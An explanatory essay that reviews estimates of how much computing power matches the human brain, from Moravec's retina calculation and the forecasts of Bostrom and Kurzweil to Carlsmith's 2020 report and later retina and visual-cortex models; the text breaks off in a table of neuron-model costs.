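# When computers match the human brain, and whether robots evolve faster than life did

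## The claims and the units they are stated in

Since the 1970s a handful of researchers have tried to estimate how fast a computer must be to match a human brain and when such a computer will exist. The best-known estimates are by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he put the requirement at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, and predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he wrote that robots would pass through stages comparable to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, repeating the evolution of human intelligence about ten million times faster than it first happened. He expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040 and robots that surpass us well before 2050.

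Moravec made the evolutionary claim in two versions, one bolder than the other. In a preview of his 1998 book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote only about hardware, saying that the information-handling capacity of computers has grown about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did. In *Rise of the Robots*, and again in *Communications of the ACM* (Moravec, 2003), he applied the same figure to the intelligence of robots, which concerns what machines can do. The hardware version could be true and the other false if computers gained speed but nobody found out how to turn it into intelligent behaviour.

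### Who made the projections, and why

Moravec came to the question because his own programs ran too slowly. For his doctorate at Stanford he worked on the Cart, a wheeled robot that slid a television camera from side to side to see obstacles in stereo. According to *Stanford Cart in 1979*, a page on Carnegie Mellon's robotics site, the Cart needed about ten minutes of computing for every metre it moved, on a machine that did one million calculations a second. It took five hours to cross one room. During that work he wrote the essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), which put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of a million. He judged that the electronics industry could close it in a decade. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," comparing artificial intelligence to early aviation, where designers without a strong engine had laboured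 over the shape of the wing.

The gap remained after a decade. According to Moravec's later account, AI researchers in the mid-1980s still worked with about 1 MIPS, because budgets per researcher had fallen as fast as computer prices.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wanted to know when to expect superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate of the brain's computing power and added his own higher estimate, a thousand times larger. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, started forecasting to plan his products. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls noticing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he modeled how quickly electronics improve and designed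 for the components he expected to be available. By *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he had expanded this model into a general theory that technology advances exponentially, which he applied to the brain among other subjects.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

All these forecasts rest on some measure of how much the brain does. The brain's signalling cells, called neurons, send brief electrical impulses, or spikes, down a branching fibre. Each branch ends at a synapse, a connection to another neuron. An arriving spike can trigger the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Most estimates count the arrivals of spikes at synapses, and call one spike arriving at one synapse a "spike through synapse".

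The usual figures are rough, with wide margins. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses roughly 10^11 (100 billion) neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He thinks a neuron most plausibly spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying synapses by spikes per second gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second for the whole brain.

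Even the neuron count is less settled than textbooks suggest. The Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely traced the popular figure of 86 billion to a study of four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), he calculates that a sample that small supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A study of five elderly women using the same counting method gives 61 to 73 billion. This hardly matters for forecasting, because the neuron count is uncertain by less than a factor of two, while the synapse count and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten.

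### Instructions, FLOPs and precision

Moravec counted in instructions. An instruction is one basic step of a computer, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing a result in memory, and 1 MIPS is a million instructions per second. Later estimates are mostly in FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, which are stored in a format similar to scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed each second. A petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop is 10^18.

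Instructions and FLOPs do not match one to one, because some instructions do no arithmetic and one instruction on a modern chip can carry out many FLOPs. Writers on the brain still usually treat them as equal, which is tolerable when estimates of the brain's computing power differ a thousandfold.

| Operations per second | In the other units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1 MIPS | The computer that steered the Stanford Cart |
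| 10^14 | 100 million MIPS, or 0.1 petaflop | Moravec's estimate for the brain |
| 2 × 10^16 | 20 petaflops | Kurzweil's estimate of 2001 |
| 10^17 | 100 petaflops | Bostrom's upper estimate |
| 2.2 × 10^18 | 2.2 exaflops | LineShine, the top-ranked supercomputer of November 2026 |

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so the same chip does far more operations per second on them. For example, Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has a speed of 317 petaflops at 64 bits, 20 exaflops at 8 bits and 40 exaflops at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

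Lux has a little over 4,000 processors, so each does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s by the strictest rating and nearly 10^16 by the loosest. One chip therefore falls just short of Moravec's estimate for the brain on the strict rating and exceeds it almost a hundredfold on the loose one. Neither rating is obviously the right one to compare with his estimate, because his own example of an instruction, adding two ten-digit numbers, takes about 33 bits, a precision between those the two ratings use.

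A computer's rating also depends on the kind of work it does. LineShine, in Shenzhen, has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that it reached 2.198, about 80% of that peak, on the standard test, which solves a large system of equations at 64 bits. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, lists it at 7.92 exaflops on a test that mixes precisions, but only 0.022 on one that depends heavily on fetching data from memory. LineShine kept first place in November 2026 on its standard score, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports. A computer's FLOP/s figure therefore needs a stated precision and test before it can be compared with a brain.

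### Three milestones

To say that a computer "matches the brain" in computing power means that it has enough FLOP/s to perform the tasks a brain performs, given the right software. It does not mean that the brain does arithmetic at that rate. Carlsmith compares this to asking how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job as an old steel one, which is a clearer question than how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) still uses the unit this way, setting one brain-equivalent at 10^16 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten, and describing it as a reference unit, with no guarantee that this much computing power would reproduce a mind.

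The term also does not imply a copy of the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail. Software that only produces the same outputs does not qualify, and it may need much less or much more computing power than an emulation.

Forecasts of when computers will match the brain often conflate three events that can happen decades apart: the world's largest supercomputer reaches the brain's computing power, a computer that costs about 1,000 dollars reaches it, or a machine thinks as well as a person.

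| Milestone | Moravec | Bostrom | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | By about 2008 | 2004–2008 at 10^14; 2015–2024 at 10^17 | By 2010 |
| A 1,000-dollar computer matches it | 2020s | No date | Around 2023 |
| A machine thinks as well as a person | By 2040 | No date; in 2008 he put superintelligence by 2033 at under 50% | By 2029 |

Moravec focused on the 1,000-dollar computer because, he argued, nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people are available for less. Kurzweil's dates for that computer are less precise than they look. In his 2001 essay, he predicts in one passage that personal computers will reach the brain's capacity around 2020, and in another that 1,000 dollars will buy that capacity around 2023. When he halved his estimate of the brain's capacity to 10^16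 in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he kept the 2023 date. The 2029 forecast for human-level AI is also Kurzweil's. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he says he made it in 1999.

In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer, at 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, had passed Moravec's figure for the human brain. He also wrote that he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence.

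### The argument as a chain

The dates rest on an argument with four steps. All three forecasters accept each step in some form, but they give different reasons and weight the steps differently.

1. *The brain's abilities need N operations per second, given the right software.* Moravec found his N by measuring robot vision programs against the retina and scaling up to the whole brain. Kurzweil's N and Bostrom's upper one come from counting neurons, connections and signals. Carlsmith, who weighed both approaches, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21.

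2. *N becomes cheap by year Y.* This link extends the past fall in the price of computing into the future. It forgives large errors in N, because if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a thousandfold mistake moves Y by only ten years. It does not forgive a slowdown in the trend. N also covers only the running of a finished system. Training one means running it a great many times, as Carlsmith points out, so the hardware for training can stay out of reach long after the hardware for running has become cheap.

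3. *The software follows.* In *Rise of the Robots* Moravec states this openly as an assumption, and he names the evidence that would count against it: some animal or human skill that still eludes robots after they have enough computing power to match the whole brain. Kurzweil calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expects much of the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design.

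4. *Progress does not stop at the human level.* Bostrom argues that AI systems would help to build better ones, and that even unchanged software would think faster on each new generation of processors. Both he and Kurzweil add that a machine can copy a skill to other machines at once, where each person has to learn it afresh.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note in the computer files of the Stanford AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputed the third link within weeks of the date on Moravec's essay. It argued that the ideas then current in artificial intelligence might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. It also suggested that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. On that view, the field lacks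 ideas rather than speed, and a date for N is little help in predicting when a machine will think.

The comparison with evolution is separate from the chain. Moravec draws it after laying out his stages of robot development, and takes it as a sign that robots will surpass us before 2050. But the stages assume that robots' behaviour improves as MIPS increase, so anyone who doubts the third link has the same reason to doubt that robots are retracing evolution ten million times faster.

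## Estimating the brain's computing power from the retina

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is based on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated how fast a computer must be to do the retina's job, then multiplied by how many times larger the whole brain is than the retina. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It can be used without knowing how neurons compute, because it depends only on what a part of the brain does. But it needs a part whose job some program can already do, and a fair way to scale up from that part to the whole brain.

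### The 1998 calculation

In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of connecting cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre carries information about one patch of the image. Moravec took that information to be a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring points, which marks an edge, or between one moment and the next, which marks motion. Robot vision programs also detected edges and motion, and they needed about 100 instructions for each detection. He put the retina's speed at ten images per second. The rest is multiplication:

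- Retina: 1 million patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The numbers for the retina are defensible if its job is to detect edges and motion. People stop seeing separate pictures at roughly ten per second, although they can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted for his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), expected Moravec's instruction counts for robot vision to be accurate.

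The factor of 100,000 is less certain. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. That gives it a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is at least 30,000 times larger. Carlsmith cites the bioengineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres, or a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. With that volume, the ratio drops to about 4,000, and Moravec's method yields 4 × 10^12 instructions per second, 25 times less than he published.

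Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Evidence that single neurons are complicated therefore refutes his estimate only if the complexity also affects the group's output.

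### From 10^12 to 10^14

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over about twenty-five years. His essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) compared the brain in two ways with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories.

Moravec based one estimate on vision. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds to apply a simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to a picture of a million points. Moravec estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations per second, because it handles ten images per second and the visual part of the cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one operation. Matching it would take 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s. He then divided by about ten, because a general-purpose computer does not have to apply every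 operation to every part of every picture, and arrived at 100,000.

The other comparison counted switching events. Moravec treated each neuron as a switch that can change between firing and not firing once per millisecond, so the brain's 40 billion neurons could generate 40 × 10^12 bits of new information per second. By the same measure, the PDP-10 could generate about 8.5 million. The brain's capacity was nearly five million times greater, which he rounded to a million. The figure for the brain is a maximum, and a neuron that spikes once a second or less uses a small part of that capacity.

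In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the estimate from those years was 10^12 operations per second, about a million PDP-10s' worth. In the mid-1980s he estimated the retina's computing power at 10^9, the same figure as in 1998, and scaled it up by neuron count to get 10^13 for the brain. For his 1998 book he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

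The last tenfold rise therefore comes entirely from the choice of multiplier, not from new knowledge about what the retina does. Even the figure of 10^13 is hard to reproduce from neuron counts alone, because it requires a ratio of 10,000. The counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of 1,000 and a total of 10^12.

### Neurons or volume

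In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg argued that Moravec should not have scaled from the retina to the brain by volume, because the tissues differ. The retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, appears to be a dense three-dimensional network that may have much more computing power. Sandberg preferred to count neurons. He took 10^8 for the retina and 10^11 to 10^12 for the brain, got a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

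Sandberg's ratio implies that Moravec's estimate was too high. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's 100 million. The upper end of Sandberg's range assumes a brain of 10^12 neurons, which Carlsmith considers too many. With 10^11, the total is 1 million MIPS, or 10^12 instructions per second.

Sandberg's argument for a higher figure is based on the cortex rather than the retina. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons each, and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others and that each of the resulting 10^14 links carries 100 spikes per second. At one instruction per spike, this comes to 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

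Moravec's reply did not mention the slip. He defended volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same energy and materials, so it should maximise useful computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He added that a neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He also rejected Sandberg's count of spikes, because the structure of a circuit determines how much useful computation its switching achieves. By that standard, his own 1970s estimate, which counted switching events, was also unsound.

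Moravec's two reasons for preferring volume support different multipliers. If energy limits computation, the natural multiplier is the ratio of the brain's energy use to the retina's, which Carlsmith puts at about 4,000. If a neuron's work grows with its number of synapses, the multiplier is the ratio of synapses, which is 100,000 to 1 million. Moravec's 100,000 is at the bottom of the synapse range and 25 times the energy ratio. Nobody knows which quantity tracks computation best, and depending on that choice alone, the estimate of the brain's computing power ranges from about 10^12 to 10^15.

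Moravec admitted that his total could be wrong in either direction. Because vision is so important and the retina must be thin and transparent, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue, which would make the total too high. But tissue without those constraints may have evolved better designs, which would make the total too low. Carlsmith adds that the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, that its neurons have fewer connections, and that its signals flow mostly in one direction instead of looping back. Several of the retina specialists he spoke to were still fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the whole brain.

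### The chess check

Moravec also used chess to support his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its special-purpose chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applies his brainpower to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the near-equal match supported his estimate.

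Deep Blue's match against Kasparov gives very little support to Moravec's retina-based estimate that the brain can perform 10^14 instructions per second. Nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency at chess. Moravec's figure of 1/30 is Deep Blue's computing power, 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, divided by his estimate for the brain. If the retina had given 10^13, the same division would have made Kasparov about 30% efficient. If it had given 10^15, an efficiency of 1/300 would have sounded just as reasonable. Only an estimate below 3 × 10^12 would look odd, because Deep Blue would then have had more computing power than Kasparov's whole brain. Even that would not be a contradiction, since Deep Blue may have used far more instructions on chess than a more efficient program would need.

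Moravec's own paper shows how inefficient humans can be at tasks that evolution did not prepare us for. He puts our ability at general calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 10^14 of his estimate for the brain. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great deal of neural activity, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Moravec's estimate did not depend on the chess match, since the preview of his 1998 book reached 100 million MIPS without it.

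Moravec also used memory to support his estimate. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have typically had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so that much memory would correspond to about 100 million MIPS. But this ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient, and Moravec names exceptions, including video processors, with many MIPS for each megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, with many megabytes for each MIPS.

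### What else the retina does

Carlsmith's main objection to the estimate of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. It adapts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, although a neuron's firing rate can vary only about a hundredfold. *Neural Ganglion Sensors* (2025), a paper on camera design, counts roughly 20 types of ganglion cell, which work in parallel to extract different features of the scene.

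One way to include all of this, even the functions nobody has identified yet, is to train a neural network to predict the spikes that ganglion cells send to the brain. Carlsmith examined two such networks:

- Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas that viewed natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the recorded activity, where the retina's own reliability was 0.8. It needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.
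- Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a network with a short-term memory on recordings from primates. It captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. Carlsmith estimates that it needs about 10^8 FLOP/s for one cell.

To scale the salamander network up to a whole retina, Carlsmith had to choose how many cells one copy could model. Nearly all the computation happens in the early layers, which process the image once for all the cells, so modeling more cells adds little. He assumed 2,500 cells, which gives about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 for a million cells. A typical experiment recorded only 5 to 15 cells. Dividing the network's computation by that number instead would give about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the retina, 200 times more. For Batty's network, he assumed one copy per cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

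The table multiplies the three retina figures by Carlsmith's scaling factors. All totals are operations per second for the whole brain.

| Scale by | Factor | Moravec's retina (10^9) | Salamander network (10^13) | Primate network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3–10^4 | 10^12–10^13 | 10^16–10^17 | 10^17–10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3–10^5 | 4 × 10^12–10^14 | 4 × 10^16–10^18 | 4 × 10^17–10^19 |
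| Synapses | 10^5–10^6 | 10^14–10^15 | 10^18–10^19 | 10^19–10^20 |

Estimates based on the networks put the brain at 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, compared with 10^12 to 10^15 from Moravec's figure. Much of this gap exists because the tasks differ. Moravec estimated the computation needed to extract useful information from an image, whereas the networks reproduce the firing of particular cells, including any detail that the rest of the brain may ignore.

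Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence. It could be too low, because the networks' designers trained them on a narrow set of small black-and-white images and left out adaptation to changing light. It could also be too high, since nobody had shown that networks of this size were necessary. He found it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would raise the computing power required 10,000 to 100,000 times. He noted that an image classifier that recognises a thousand kinds of object in larger colour images needs only about 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. The salamander network needs about as much to predict the responses of 2,500 cells.

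### Retina models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models suggest that the networks Carlsmith used are larger than necessary, though not by enough to close the gap. In *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025) rebuilt the salamander network and compared it with models that describe the cells' activity as changing continuously over time. On the largest of their three recordings, which covered 27 cells, the rebuilt network had about 422,000 parameters and the best of the new models had about 60,000. The smaller model was closer to the actual firing rates on average but worse at predicting when the peaks occur, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.59.

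Across the recordings, the new models had five to eight times fewer parameters. The number of parameters doesn't determine the number of FLOPs, because a network can reuse one small filter at every point of an image. But if the computation fell in the same proportion, the salamander figure for the whole retina would drop from 10^13 to between 1 and 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is still more than a thousand times Moravec's figure.

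A model can also be too simple. According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), two layers of processing are often enough to predict how ganglion cells respond to flashed still images, but moving natural scenes seem to require at least three. Moravec's calculation uses a single edge or motion detection per patch, which is simpler than either.

But adding functions need not take much more computation. *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (2026) describes a three-stage model that runs on a specialised vision chip and includes a stage that adjusts to local contrast. The model leaves out the details of individual cells but captures adaptation to changing light better than standard models with fixed responses. This supports Carlsmith's suspicion that the retina's extra functions do not take 10,000 times as much computation as detecting edges and motion. A more certain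 answer would require someone to build a model that supplies everything the brain needs from the eye with as little computation as possible, and current retina models are built for other purposes.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith made a similar estimate from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. He replaced Moravec's edge detector with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. On a standard test, its five best guesses included the correct label 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's did. It needs about 10^9 FLOPs per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise.

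The comparison has some basis in biology. Classifiers like this one develop detectors for edges, curves and colours that resemble those in the visual cortex. Researchers have also used networks trained on image recognition to predict about half of the explainable variation in the spikes of monkey neurons.

Scaling up requires guessing how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this kind of recognition and how much more computing a classifier would need to match people fully. Classifiers of the time failed on slightly altered images that would not fool a person, and could recognize far fewer categories than people can. Carlsmith tried three combinations of these guesses. He estimated that the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that V1, its main entry area, has 0.3 to 3%.

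| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used for recognition | Share of whole brain | Extra computing to match people | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10^13–10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10^15–10^16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

In the middle row, 10^10 FLOP/s times 100 is 10^12, and dividing by 0.01 to 0.1% gives 10^15 to 10^16. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", and the share of cortex is the more doubtful of the two. The visual cortex does not divide neatly into tasks. In mice, the neurons in V1 that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. In one study of 307 neurons in monkey V1, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half. Carlsmith compares estimating that share to asking what fraction of a horse's legs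 a wheelbarrow automates, which may have no sensible answer, even a rough one.

The estimate also depends on the task chosen. A network that also locates each object in the picture used 300 times as many FLOPs per image as the classifier, so starting from it would raise every row of the table. Other versions of the functional method give lower totals. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, got 10^12 FLOP/s from speech recognition and 10^13 from translation. Kurzweil got 10^14 from software that locates sounds. Both divided the FLOP/s a program needed by a guess at the fraction of the brain that does the same task, between 0.1 and 1%.

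Carlsmith gets a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by counting neurons and synapses, and he treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that this range is not far too low. He gives the functional method less weight than the count.

Research published since then strengthens his doubts about large networks. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a large network that predicts the responses of neurons in V4, a later-stage area of the macaque's visual cortex. They then found models that predict almost as well and are about a thousand times smaller, according to a press account, *Shrinking an AI Vision Model 1,000-Fold*. They also found strong compression in V1 and another visual area, and conclude that predicting an individual neuron's responses does not take a large network.

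Each compact model predicts the activity of only one neuron, so its small size doesn't justify cutting the higher estimates for the brain a thousandfold. A large network does most of its computation once for many neurons together, as in Carlsmith's calculation for the salamander retina. A thousand separate models, each a thousandth of the size of the large network, would need about as much computation as that network. The saving for a whole brain area depends on how much computation the small models could share.

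## Estimating the brain's computing power from its neurons and synapses

The other common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to decide which events in the brain matter for the tasks it performs, count how many happen each second, and work out how much computation each one takes. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. Researchers can use it without a program that already does the job of some part of the brain, but they must judge how much biological detail a computer would have to reproduce, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

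Most of these estimates use the same formula:

*operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per spike*

The first three factors give the number of spikes through synapses per second. The last one converts that number into computing power.

### One formula, different inputs

Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second. He rounded it to 10^17 and counted each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal that stands out from the brain's noise.

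In 1999, Kurzweil assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he derived the rate from the five milliseconds a neuron needs to reset after a spike, and rounded the total to 10^16, his figure for matching the brain's function. This left a margin above his estimates from existing software, which included 10^15 from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce one person's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations per signal instead of one, to capture how inputs interact inside a neuron, which raised the total to 10^19.

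The table adds two other estimates that Carlsmith collected, by Sarpeshkar (2010) and by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). The last column replaces each author's firing rate with Carlsmith's and keeps everything else the same.

| Estimate | Synapses in the brain | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Total | Total at 0.1–1 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13–10^14 |
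| Kurzweil, 2005, detailed simulation | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 10^19, after rounding | 10^16–10^17 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^14–2.5 × 10^15 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | About 50 | 6 × 10^16 | 10^15–10^16 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^14–10^15 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 1–100 | 10^13–10^17 | Unchanged |

The estimates use firing rates that differ by a factor of up to 2,000, while their synapse counts differ by a factor of ten at most. The firing rate accounts for most of the gap between Carlsmith and the earlier forecasters, and with his rate, all the totals fall within his range. The remaining differences come mainly from the number of operations assigned to each spike, which ranges from one to a thousand.

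That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Carlsmith points out, the estimates all rely on one approach, and if that approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

### How often neurons fire

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to average that rate. From the energy available, Lennie (2003), whose work Carlsmith relies on, estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. Assuming that each spike uses less energy raised his estimate to 0.94. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Bostrom's rate of 100 and Kurzweil's of 200 are therefore closer to a neuron's maximum firing rate than to its average.

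Electrical recordings give averages between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but these averages may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in the main visual area of a cat's cortex are nearly silent. The experts Carlsmith consulted usually assumed 1 to 10 spikes per second. He thinks an average of 10 is possible but unlikely, and it would raise the top of his range to 10^18.

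A newer calculation applies the energy argument to the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues started from the oxygen that the fly's brain consumes at rest, which supplies about 5 × 10^12 molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, every second. Divided among 140,000 neurons, at 9 million molecules per spike, that is enough for about 4 spikes per second per neuron. The true average must be lower, because the calculation leaves nothing for synapses or for keeping cells alive. The result shows that energy rules out an average of 100 spikes per second in a much smaller brain too, though it doesn't determine the human rate.

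The number of synapses is less certain than it appears in the table. Zanichelli and colleagues give 8,000 to 30,000 per neuron in mammals, while the estimates in the table are based on 1,000 to 10,000. If every human neuron had 30,000 synapses, the top of Carlsmith's range would triple.

### What one spike costs

When a spike arrives at a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can represent this by adding one number to another, which takes one FLOP. The brain's synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second in total, so a program would need 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s to represent them all this way.

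Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for these FLOPs. The studies he cites suggest that a synapse's strength carries between a fraction of a bit and about five bits of information, and that a neuron's voltage is meaningful to six or seven bits. So his estimate should be compared with a modern chip's low-precision rating.

How bits are converted to operations can change an estimate more than any biological input except the firing rate. Bostrom counted a five-bit signal as five operations. Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology, estimated in 1996 that the brain handles 10^14 bits per second. He divided by 64, because supercomputers then worked with 64-bit numbers, and got about 10^12 FLOP/s. The same division would reduce Bostrom's 2.5 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^15.

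Real synapses are more complicated than one addition. The channels that let charge into the receiving neuron open and close gradually, so the effect of a spike rises and fades over time. Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for that alone. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs per spike covers this and leaves room for other complications. Synapses are also unreliable, and at some of them fewer than one spike in ten releases a chemical signal. This probably adds little computation, since a program can imitate it by drawing a random number. However, Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, considers it an open question whether the brain uses this randomness in more complex ways.

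All of these figures assume that a synapse needs no computation except when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, typically once per millisecond. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the estimates based on spikes. Carlsmith treats the computation spent on idle synapses as an engineering problem, and some programmers have already avoided it. A large simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) updated its neurons at every time step but its synapses only when spikes arrived.

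A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem negligible. But a neuron model usually has to run at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives, and this cancels out much of the saving. Carlsmith's budget covers three models of increasing realism:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
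| Sums its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, simplified equations that reproduce spiking, every millisecond | 10,000 | 10^15 |
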